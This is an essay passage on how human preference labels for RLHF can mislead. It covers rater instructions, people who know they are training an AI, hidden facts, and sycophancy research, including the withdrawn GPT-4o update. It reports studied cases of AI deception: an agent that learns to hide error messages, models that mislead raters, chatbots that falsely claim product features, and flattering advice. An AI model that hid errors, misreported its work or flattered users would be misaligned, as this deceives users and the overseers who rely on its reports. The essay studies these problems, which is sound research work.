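Showing people the numbers and training them both had large effects on partial return. Changing only the question moved choices about ten points toward partial return and had no reliable effect on regret. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favor change in expected return, but it significantly shifted choices toward regret, by a measure based on how probable each model made people's choices. The researchers had picked the questions in the earlier experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them, and the result suggests that experts can't reliably predict what a wording will do.

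Training on regret did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale, those trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to work out the measure at 4.6, compared with 6.0. But a difficulty of 2.4 is still near the easy end, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group already matched regret 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which untrained people already seem to do.

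These experiments were small. The first had about 40 people per group, and the later ones had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although each person made about 50, so the results are less certain than the tests indicate. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game, including 33 of 60 in the main question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

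Getting people's choices to match a measure is useful only if it helps an algorithm recover the rewards. To test this, the team learned rewards from each group's choices and checked how often a vehicle guided by those rewards drove almost perfectly. Steered choices usually gave better results than the control group's. The main exception was training people on partial return in the original game, which changed their choices but produced poor driving.

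The likely cause was the set of paths. If every path has three moves, adding a point to the reward for each move raises both totals by three, so it doesn't change which path is better. But it can change whether the vehicle should finish quickly or keep driving around. Choices between equally long paths can't reveal this, so better instructions couldn't make up for the missing comparisons. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early.

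### Correcting a measurement or manufacturing the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express their rewards without changing the rewards themselves. This is plausible in the driving game, because everyone had learned the same point values and the researchers could compare what the algorithm learned with those values. They also considered whether steering had taught people the points better. If it had, a steered group's choices should have fitted every measure better, and they didn't.

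The same experiment shows how instructions can replace a person's judgment. After the main training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The two groups followed their rules about equally often, so no one could tell from the choices alone that the regret group mostly agreed with its rule while the partial return group was often just following instructions.

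Untrained people's judgments were already closer to regret, so training them to use partial return moves them away from their usual way of judging to make their answers suit a simpler algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend this option. They argue that even a perfect description of how people choose might be hard to compute with or need too much data, and that a developer who knows raters compared the scores earned so far can interpret their answers correctly. This defense depends on the developer using the instruction when reading the labels. Anyone who later reused the dataset as a record of which paths people prefer would misread it.

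Nobody can look up the true rewards for chatbot responses, but some instructions are still easier to defend as corrections than others. Suppose raters want to pick the more accurate of two medical answers but tend to be swayed by length. Telling them to ignore length and check the dosage helps them do what they intended, and a pharmacist can test whether their accuracy improved. Telling them to prefer the answer that recommends a doctor, by contrast, settles in advance how much caution is worth, something a developer might have wanted to learn from raters.

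A developer can test whether raters' choices reflect their own views or the instructions by giving two groups opposite instructions about the same responses. If the choices reverse, they mostly reflect the instructions. If both groups keep rejecting certain responses, that is evidence of a view the raters already held. Asking raters whether they agree with the guideline, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, is cheaper and catches some of the same cases.

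Asking raters to reflect can also change their judgments, even when the instructions don't name a preferred answer. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), people rated fairness while considering how their social position shaped their view. Several became more aware of kinds of discrimination they hadn't experienced, and some revised their judgments. Others found the exercise emotionally demanding and put less effort into it. The revised ratings might be more carefully considered, or they might reflect what people thought a reflective person should say.

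### When people know they are training an AI

People can change their answers because of what they think the answers are for, even when nobody asks them to. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

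In five experiments, some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI to propose splits. These participants changed their behavior to teach it to make fair proposals, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news release about the study.

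In an earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. Participants in the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the AI would learn from their responses, and they expected to meet this AI in a later session. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but the groups did not differ on higher offers.

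Participants could have done this for their own gain, since a fairer AI would have paid them more later. So in the second experiment, with 335 people, one group trained an AI that only other participants would encounter. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for themselves, and both did so more often than the control group.

Participants received 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round as a bonus, so turning down a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. The team notes that people tend to accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake. The webcam picture may also have made participants feel watched, and people who feel watched may act more fairly whether or not an AI is learning from them.

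In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept up their changed behavior. The researchers call this a habit. It could also be a preference that people formed while training the AI and then kept, much as people who accepted a swapped photograph later favored that face. In either case, a record of what these people "normally" choose now reflects their earlier participation.

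### Intuition or principle

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether participants thought about what they were teaching an AI. The study reversed the AI's role, so participants trained it to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a later session. A participant who wanted the most money should have accepted low offers. Doing so would have earned money immediately and, for participants who would later make proposals to the AI, taught it to accept their own low offers. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

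The design separates people who maximize their earnings from people who don't, but it is less good at separating intuition from principle. Someone who thinks carefully and decides that no AI should learn to accept unfair treatment would reject the offers, as would someone acting on intuition. The team hadn't asked participants about their motives, and Kool, one of the researchers, suggested that the 2024 results may reflect a natural tendency to turn down unfair offers without thinking about the consequences.

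Whether people read about the training also seems to matter. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could consent to AI training and choose whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most consented, and most didn't read the information. Those who consented without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Since the readers chose to read, they may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, long and short notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior.

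### Answering as a user or as a trainer

Treiman and colleagues treat the choices people make without an AI in mind as the baseline, and describe how people behave when training an AI as a departure from it. This is the right baseline for a developer who wants to predict what people will do. For example, a shopping assistant that learned from customers who were trying to set a good example would recommend vegetables to people who usually buy crisps.

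But choosing for oneself differs from setting a standard for others, and the standard may be closer to what people value. Someone might accept $2 from a stranger because it is better than nothing, and still think that a system dealing with thousands of people should offer more. Likewise, a rater might enjoy a flattering response to their own poem but choose the frank one after learning that their choice will train a model for everybody. If the developer wants to know how people think an AI should behave, the frank choice is better evidence. The small cost that participants paid is also evidence that they were sincere, since professing fairness in a questionnaire costs nothing.

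This argument has limits, because people who know they are training a system can also try to steer it. Suppose a rater thinks a model should hedge in about half of its answers, but believes other raters always reward confidence. To pull the average back, this rater picks the hedged response every time. The labels then suggest an extreme preference that the rater doesn't have. Some people also want to teach a system harmful behavior rather than fairness. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages.

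Preference datasets mix judgments made with different purposes in mind. Contractors generally know that they are working on an AI system, while someone who votes for a response in the middle of a chat may be thinking only about their own question. A developer could measure the difference this makes by asking some raters which response they would want for themselves and others which response the model should give to anyone who asks. The choice of question matters little unless the answers differ, in which case pooling them averages two different judgments.

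## What raters cannot see: hidden facts and later consequences

A rater who knows what they prefer, reads every word and answers consistently can still pick the response that serves the user worse. The rater may be unable to check a fact, such as whether a price in the response is correct, or the response may have an effect after the rating, such as a quarrel caused by bad advice. Someone with more time or access could look up the fact when the response is rated, but the later effect hasn't happened yet, so the rater can only predict it.

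### A response that looks better than it is

Suppose a wheelchair user asks a model whether a small hotel has step-free access, and the hotel's listing doesn't say. Response A says yes. Response B says the listing doesn't mention access and suggests phoning before booking. The rater cares only about the outcome for the user. A correct yes is worth 2 points because it saves a phone call, a wrong yes is worth −10 because it leaves the user stuck outside, and Response B is worth 0.

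The rater can't see the listing and assumes that an answer this definite is right 90% of the time, but only half of such hotels have step-free access.

| | Chance that A is right | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater believes | 90% | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 | 0 |
| What is true | 50% | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 | 0 |

If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their believed values as scores, they pick A 69% of the time. Suppose the starting model gives answers like A to 20% of such questions. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of those answers by about 3,000, so the model gives them more than 99% of the time. The average value of its answers rises from 0.16 to 0.8 according to the raters' beliefs, but the true average falls from −0.8 to −4. If the raters had known the true odds, the same training would have almost eliminated answers like A.

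The raters reasonably want the user to get into the hotel. But their labels combine that preference with a false belief about response A, and the reward model can't separate the preference from the belief.

### Training on a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of hidden facts. Under partial observation, a rater sees only a record of what an AI system did, such as a log file, and different events can leave the same record. The rater judges the record by the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Standard RLHF treats this judgment as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns how good each course of events looks to the rater and trains the system to look as good as possible.

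In their main example, an AI agent has two pieces of software to install and can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

In a made-up example, half of all installation attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −4, because the user doesn't know what to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log has no record of the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the step, so the rater gives this case an expected value of −0.8.

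| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hides errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.6 |

Training favors hiding errors here, and would continue to do so unless the rater suspected a hidden failure more than 75% of the time.

Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater is off. The overestimation error is the amount by which events look better than they are, and the underestimation error is the amount by which they look worse. Either error is zero when it doesn't apply. They then define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing an agent with the one that is truly best:

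- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent causes more overestimation on average than the best agent does, and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the agent causes less underestimation on average than the best agent does, but its true value is lower. It pays too much to make its good work visible.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because it makes raters overestimate the agent's performance by an average of 1.6 points, while showing errors leads to no overestimation on average. Overjustification can occur when a successful installation leaves no message. A suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

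Their theorem concerns cases where the agent that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, and the truly best agent doesn't look best. In such a case, the best-looking agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

An agent's apparent value equals its true value plus raters' overestimation minus their underestimation. The agent that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best agent but a lower true value, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. For the agent that hides errors, the apparent value of 2.6 consists of a true value of 1 plus an overestimation of 1.6, with no underestimation.

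The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking behavior differs from the best behavior, or how much value is lost when it does. It assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the true optimum, and that a given event always leaves the same record. It also assumes a single rater whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, given what they believe. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, since real raters follow the formula less closely. "Deceptive" here means only that the agent scores higher by causing false beliefs, not that it intends to. The analysis also leaves out systems that describe their own work to the rater, as chatbots often do, which gives them another way to create a false impression.

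A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four cases where standard training failed, and the correction found the best behavior in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the rater's choices couldn't show which was better.

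### Approval without correctness

In an early experiment with real people, ordinary RLHF seemed to produce this kind of failure. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. After RLHF, people approved of the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but its correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, they accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before.

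Later work casts doubt on how typical this is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model hadn't seen the stories, so it could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being correct.

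The three researchers repeated one version of the experiment with the full stories and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the cut-off stories, accuracy was still close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had also been cut off. They still think the general risk is real. Wen's experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a grader can't check answers than of how often normal training creates that situation.

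### AI assistance and expert raters

Developers could give raters an AI assistant that points out what the raters miss. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the early results as mixed. CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' work, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, helped only when the debaters had more information than the judge.

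A much larger test followed in 2026. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from an AI system, each with a short rationale, or a task that the system had split into parts and mostly filled in. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was right, without help and then with it:

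| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the AI system got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Filled-in parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the questions the system got right but corrected far fewer of its errors. On one set of tasks about deception, some people chose from a list of the system's candidate answers without seeing how it ranked them. When the top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time.

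The team doesn't treat the differences between groups as proof that the help caused them. The assistants also couldn't search the web, which probably lowered accuracy on factual questions. Help did raise accuracy by more than 30 points on one small set of questions about bias. But the overall pattern is a bad sign for preference data, because an assistant similar to the model in training will tend to make errors in the same places as the model, which is where the developer most needs independent judgment.

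Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. When they noticed an error, they didn't always change their own scores. They revised their scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

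### Ratings given in hindsight

Another remedy is to ask people after they have learned the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates the outcome so that people don't have to experience it.

The method relies on two ways to value a conversation. Its foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what they believe when the conversation ends. Its hindsight value is the expected benefit according to a separate model of the world that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. In the hotel example, response A has a foresight value of 0.8 and a hindsight value of −4. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to better decisions.

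Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate for this to work, because the chatbot can't influence the errors and so gains nothing by distorting the facts. Even without a reward for misleading people, the chatbot could still learn to give bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicted that cheap televisions soon break, for example, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive ones.

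The team tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation was about three options, such as three televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all of this information, though a few entries were marked "not specified". The user had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which options met it. The user then chose one option or none.

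The researchers scored the result by its true utility:

- 0 if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option failed the requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, if the chosen option met the requirement

A user who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

All the feedback used in training came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the user, judged which of two conversations was better, and simulated the outcomes. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. In one condition, it judged conversations as soon as they ended. In others, it first received some or all of the information about the outcome.

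When chatbots were trained on immediate judgments, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping task, utility dropped below zero, meaning users would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When chatbots were trained with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, and one truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The same contrast appeared in restaurant and course advice. The shopping chatbots also differed on general tests they hadn't been trained for, including a set of hallucination tests on which the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate judgments 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

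Real people took part only in the evaluation. Two hundred participants recruited online each used one of two shopping chatbots to look for a product that met an assigned requirement. They rated the service, and those who had "bought" something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
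|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgments, those ratings had no detectable relationship with true utility.

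The study is stronger evidence about hidden facts than about later consequences. A television's resolution is fixed before anyone buys it, and participants learned it minutes after the conversation rather than by using the television over time. They also spent no money of their own. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more flexible simulation.

Good luck also raises hindsight ratings and bad luck lowers them, as happened in the game with tunnels when drivers were scored by their results. Luck averages out over many users, but not if the developer has only a few ratings or if disappointed users are more likely to reply.

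### Thumbs-up data and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is an everyday example of this problem, because agreement is pleasant right away and any harm it does tends to come later or fall on someone else. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

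OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses. Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs data.

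Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision. The trial couldn't have caught the problem reliably because, like the new reward, it relied on how users reacted at the time. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

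Reward models fitted to raters' comparisons can have the same bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, using 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses made the final answer more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

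The paper also suggests that the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, since they may share the mistake in it. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors mostly judged responses to other people's prompts. The researchers haven't tested this idea.

### The effects of flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such agreement affects people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the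 poster 51% of the time.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged their side to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with either a sycophantic or a critical model.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in one of the imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

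Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A preference dataset would record the higher quality ratings but not the change in how people treated each other.

The experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, because the critical model disapproved of what people had done and there was no neutral condition. The researchers left one out because participants often read neutral responses as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who became more sure of themselves may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions and messages, not what happened to the relationships.

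In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences but questioned the methods. In their response, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant. That weakens the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared randomly assigned groups of participants.

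### When enjoyment is part of what people want

Someone could object that feeling supported is a benefit in itself. On this view, a high rating from a person who wanted comfort and got it is correct, and researchers who call it a mistake are replacing the user's values with their own.

The objection fails when people are wrong about what they are getting. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they had received an outside view, so they weren't knowingly giving one up for comfort. In the hindsight study, the two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so the misled shoppers didn't enjoy the service noticeably more than the others.

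In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each talked about a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They had tried the alternatives and gave a reason that fits what they received, so their choice looks like a real preference for being understood.

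The team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They didn't spend less time with other people, their emotional well-being was no different, and they felt no better understood by others.

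A drop of 0.19 points is small, and someone might reasonably accept it in return for feeling understood several times a week. The 500 participants' choice between chatbots doesn't show whether they would accept it, because nobody told them about the drop. The choice also doesn't show how much good advice people would give up for comfort, just as a preference for short answers doesn't show how many warning signs a rater would leave out to get one.

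Asking the same users later might not help. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and continued to find it more helpful than users of the neutral chatbot found theirs. A developer who tracked long-term satisfaction would have seen good results throughout, because the harm appeared only in answers to a separate question about friends and family. In the conflicts that Cheng's participants described, part of the harm would fall on the person who never got an apology, and that person doesn't rate the chatbot.

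## Whether there is a true preference behind the answers

A label can only be mistaken by some standard. The hotel label was a mistake because everyone involved wanted the guest to get through the door. It's harder to say whether someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot, and keeps enjoying it, has chosen badly. Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards for what a person truly prefers, and the same label can be good by one standard and bad by another.

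Suppose an office worker asks a model whether to quit and open a bakery. Response A is warm and encouraging. Response B is friendly too, and estimates the start-up costs. Response C is a dry list of costs and permits. Response D ignores the question and gives a bread recipe. A rater compares A with B and picks A.

### What a fully informed person would want

On one view, the pick is mistaken if the rater would have chosen B knowing all the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's rational wants as those they would have if they knew these facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted only desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that reviews such definitions, gives an example in their favor. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking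 it is water, doesn't really want to drink what is in the glass.

Knowing more can also change what a person needs. Someone on the way to the cinema should look up the schedule, but wouldn't want to if they already knew it. Peter Railton therefore asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want.

This standard works well for facts that people can look up, and ratings given in hindsight come close to it. It works less well for choices between ways of life, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called it unworkable. To advise on the bakery, a fully informed advisor might have to know what it is like to live both lives. But after ten years as a baker, the advisor might find an office unbearable and no longer be able to judge it as an office worker would. To avoid this, the advisor could live one life, forget it, live the other, and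 then recover both sets of memories. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane.

A person's outlook changes with age, so their fully informed self at 30 may disagree with their fully informed self at 50. A fully informed self, used to perfect knowledge, might also advise that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

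The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further problems in 1995, as Norlin (1995) describes in a review. First, the advisor must empathize with a tactless person's friends to understand how they feel, but the tactless person may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what an imaginary chocolate lover would. Second, Rosati argued that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity, because an advisor able to do so would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

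Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information, so they might not rule out a standard based on everything the person is capable of knowing. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, from different times and along different life paths, and letting them vote and trade. This avoids the forgetting and gives conflicting versions a way to settle their differences, but no version will have lived every life, and someone has to choose which versions to include. The essay argues that such flaws matter less if the method is used to estimate what a person values than if it is used to define it, because an estimate needn't be right in every case.

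A developer can therefore show raters typical start-up costs and ask again. If the rater switches to B, the first label was uninformed. If the rater still picks A, the remaining uncertainty may be about what running a bakery would be like, which a fact sheet can't resolve.

### Choices that survive every format

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid asking what people want underneath their choices. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, and they leave the pair unranked if the person's choices conflict.

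To apply the rule, someone has to separate the options from the circumstances of choosing, which Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. They suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A car's color would stay the same, so it is part of the option. The tone of an AI response is also part of the option, but the response's position on the rating page is an ancillary condition because the user never sees that page.

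Suppose one rater judges the four bakery responses in three formats: scoring each one individually, comparing pairs side by side, and comparing pairs on a page that breaks each response into a list of claims. In the first format, the response with the higher score counts as the rater's choice.

| Pair | Scored alone | Side by side | Listed claims | Ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B | None |
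| A and C | A | A | C | None |
| B and C | B | B | B | B above C |
| A and D | A | A | A | A above D |
| B and D | B | B | B | B above D |
| C and D | C | C | C | C above D |

The rule leaves two of the six pairs unranked. Three of the four rankings it gives place a real answer above an irrelevant recipe, so it ranks only one of the three pairs of real answers.

More data can only remove rankings. Suppose the rater then sees all four responses on one page, gets tired of reading and picks C because it is the shortest. The rater has now chosen C while B was available, so B no longer ranks above C. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar case, loosely based on an experiment with jam. A shopper picks strawberry over any other single flavor but takes nothing when offered thirty. They consider both conclusions reasonable, that strawberry is best for this shopper and that taking nothing is.

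Ordinary slips have the same effect. A rater who prefers B but misclicks 5% of the time has only a 36% chance of choosing B in all 20 showings. The rule is also meant for one person's choices. If it were applied to a pool of raters, a single dissenter would be enough to leave a pair unranked.

In return, the rule never ranks another response above the one the rater picked from the same set. Bernheim and Rangel proved that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. They also proved that the rankings never form a loop, but that proof requires choices from every finite set of options, whereas preference data often contain only pairs. A rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A produces a loop. If the same rater also picks A when all three are available, the rule no longer ranks A and C, which removes the loop.

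To rank more pairs, a developer can discard choices that people made while confused or manipulated. If the developer drops the scores people gave to each answer on its own, because thoroughness is hard to judge without a comparison, B ranks above A. Dropping the judgments based on listed claims instead, because the lists hide warmth, leaves A and B unranked but puts A above C. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes, and they accept that the choices alone can't determine which to discard. They also warn that choices might be so inconsistent across all conceivable situations that they are nearly useless as a guide.

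### A stable preference behind biased choices

Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as distorted signs of a consistent preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine attempts to recover that preference, which they call preference purification. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy suppliers sometimes sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It's safe to assume these customers would rather pay less.

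A more ambitious approach is to estimate the biases in people's answers and remove them. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed this for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers were inconsistent. The doctor would fit a model that includes the patient's biases, such as misjudging probabilities and giving losses extra weight, then set those biases to zero and choose a treatment based on the preferences that remain. A developer could treat labels the same way by estimating how much length helps a response win and then removing that effect.

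Infante and colleagues argue that in many cases there may be no consistent preference to recover. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but the data don't show which valuation is wrong.

They then imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. If those feelings and facts don't settle whether cake is better, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking the dish at the front. He could make himself consistent by adopting an arbitrary preference, but he would be inventing that preference rather than discovering it in Joe. In their view,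 purification wrongly assumes that an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences is trapped inside a shell of human psychology.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification but denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. In their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the behavioral economists' approach. More recently, *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends informed preferences against the inner-agent objection and four other objections. A defender can also allow true preferences to vary with context. For example, someone may sincerely want short answers on a phone and long ones at a desk.

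The energy tariff example suggests that a developer can safely correct labels when mistakes can be identified without asking the raters. Anyone can rank the tariffs by price, so customers' mistakes are clear. Similarly, anyone can check that repetition in a response adds nothing, so removing its effect on the labels is easy to defend. Warmth is more like the mug example, because a developer may be able to tell from the labels that it influenced the rater, but not whether it should have.

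### What people endorse on reflection

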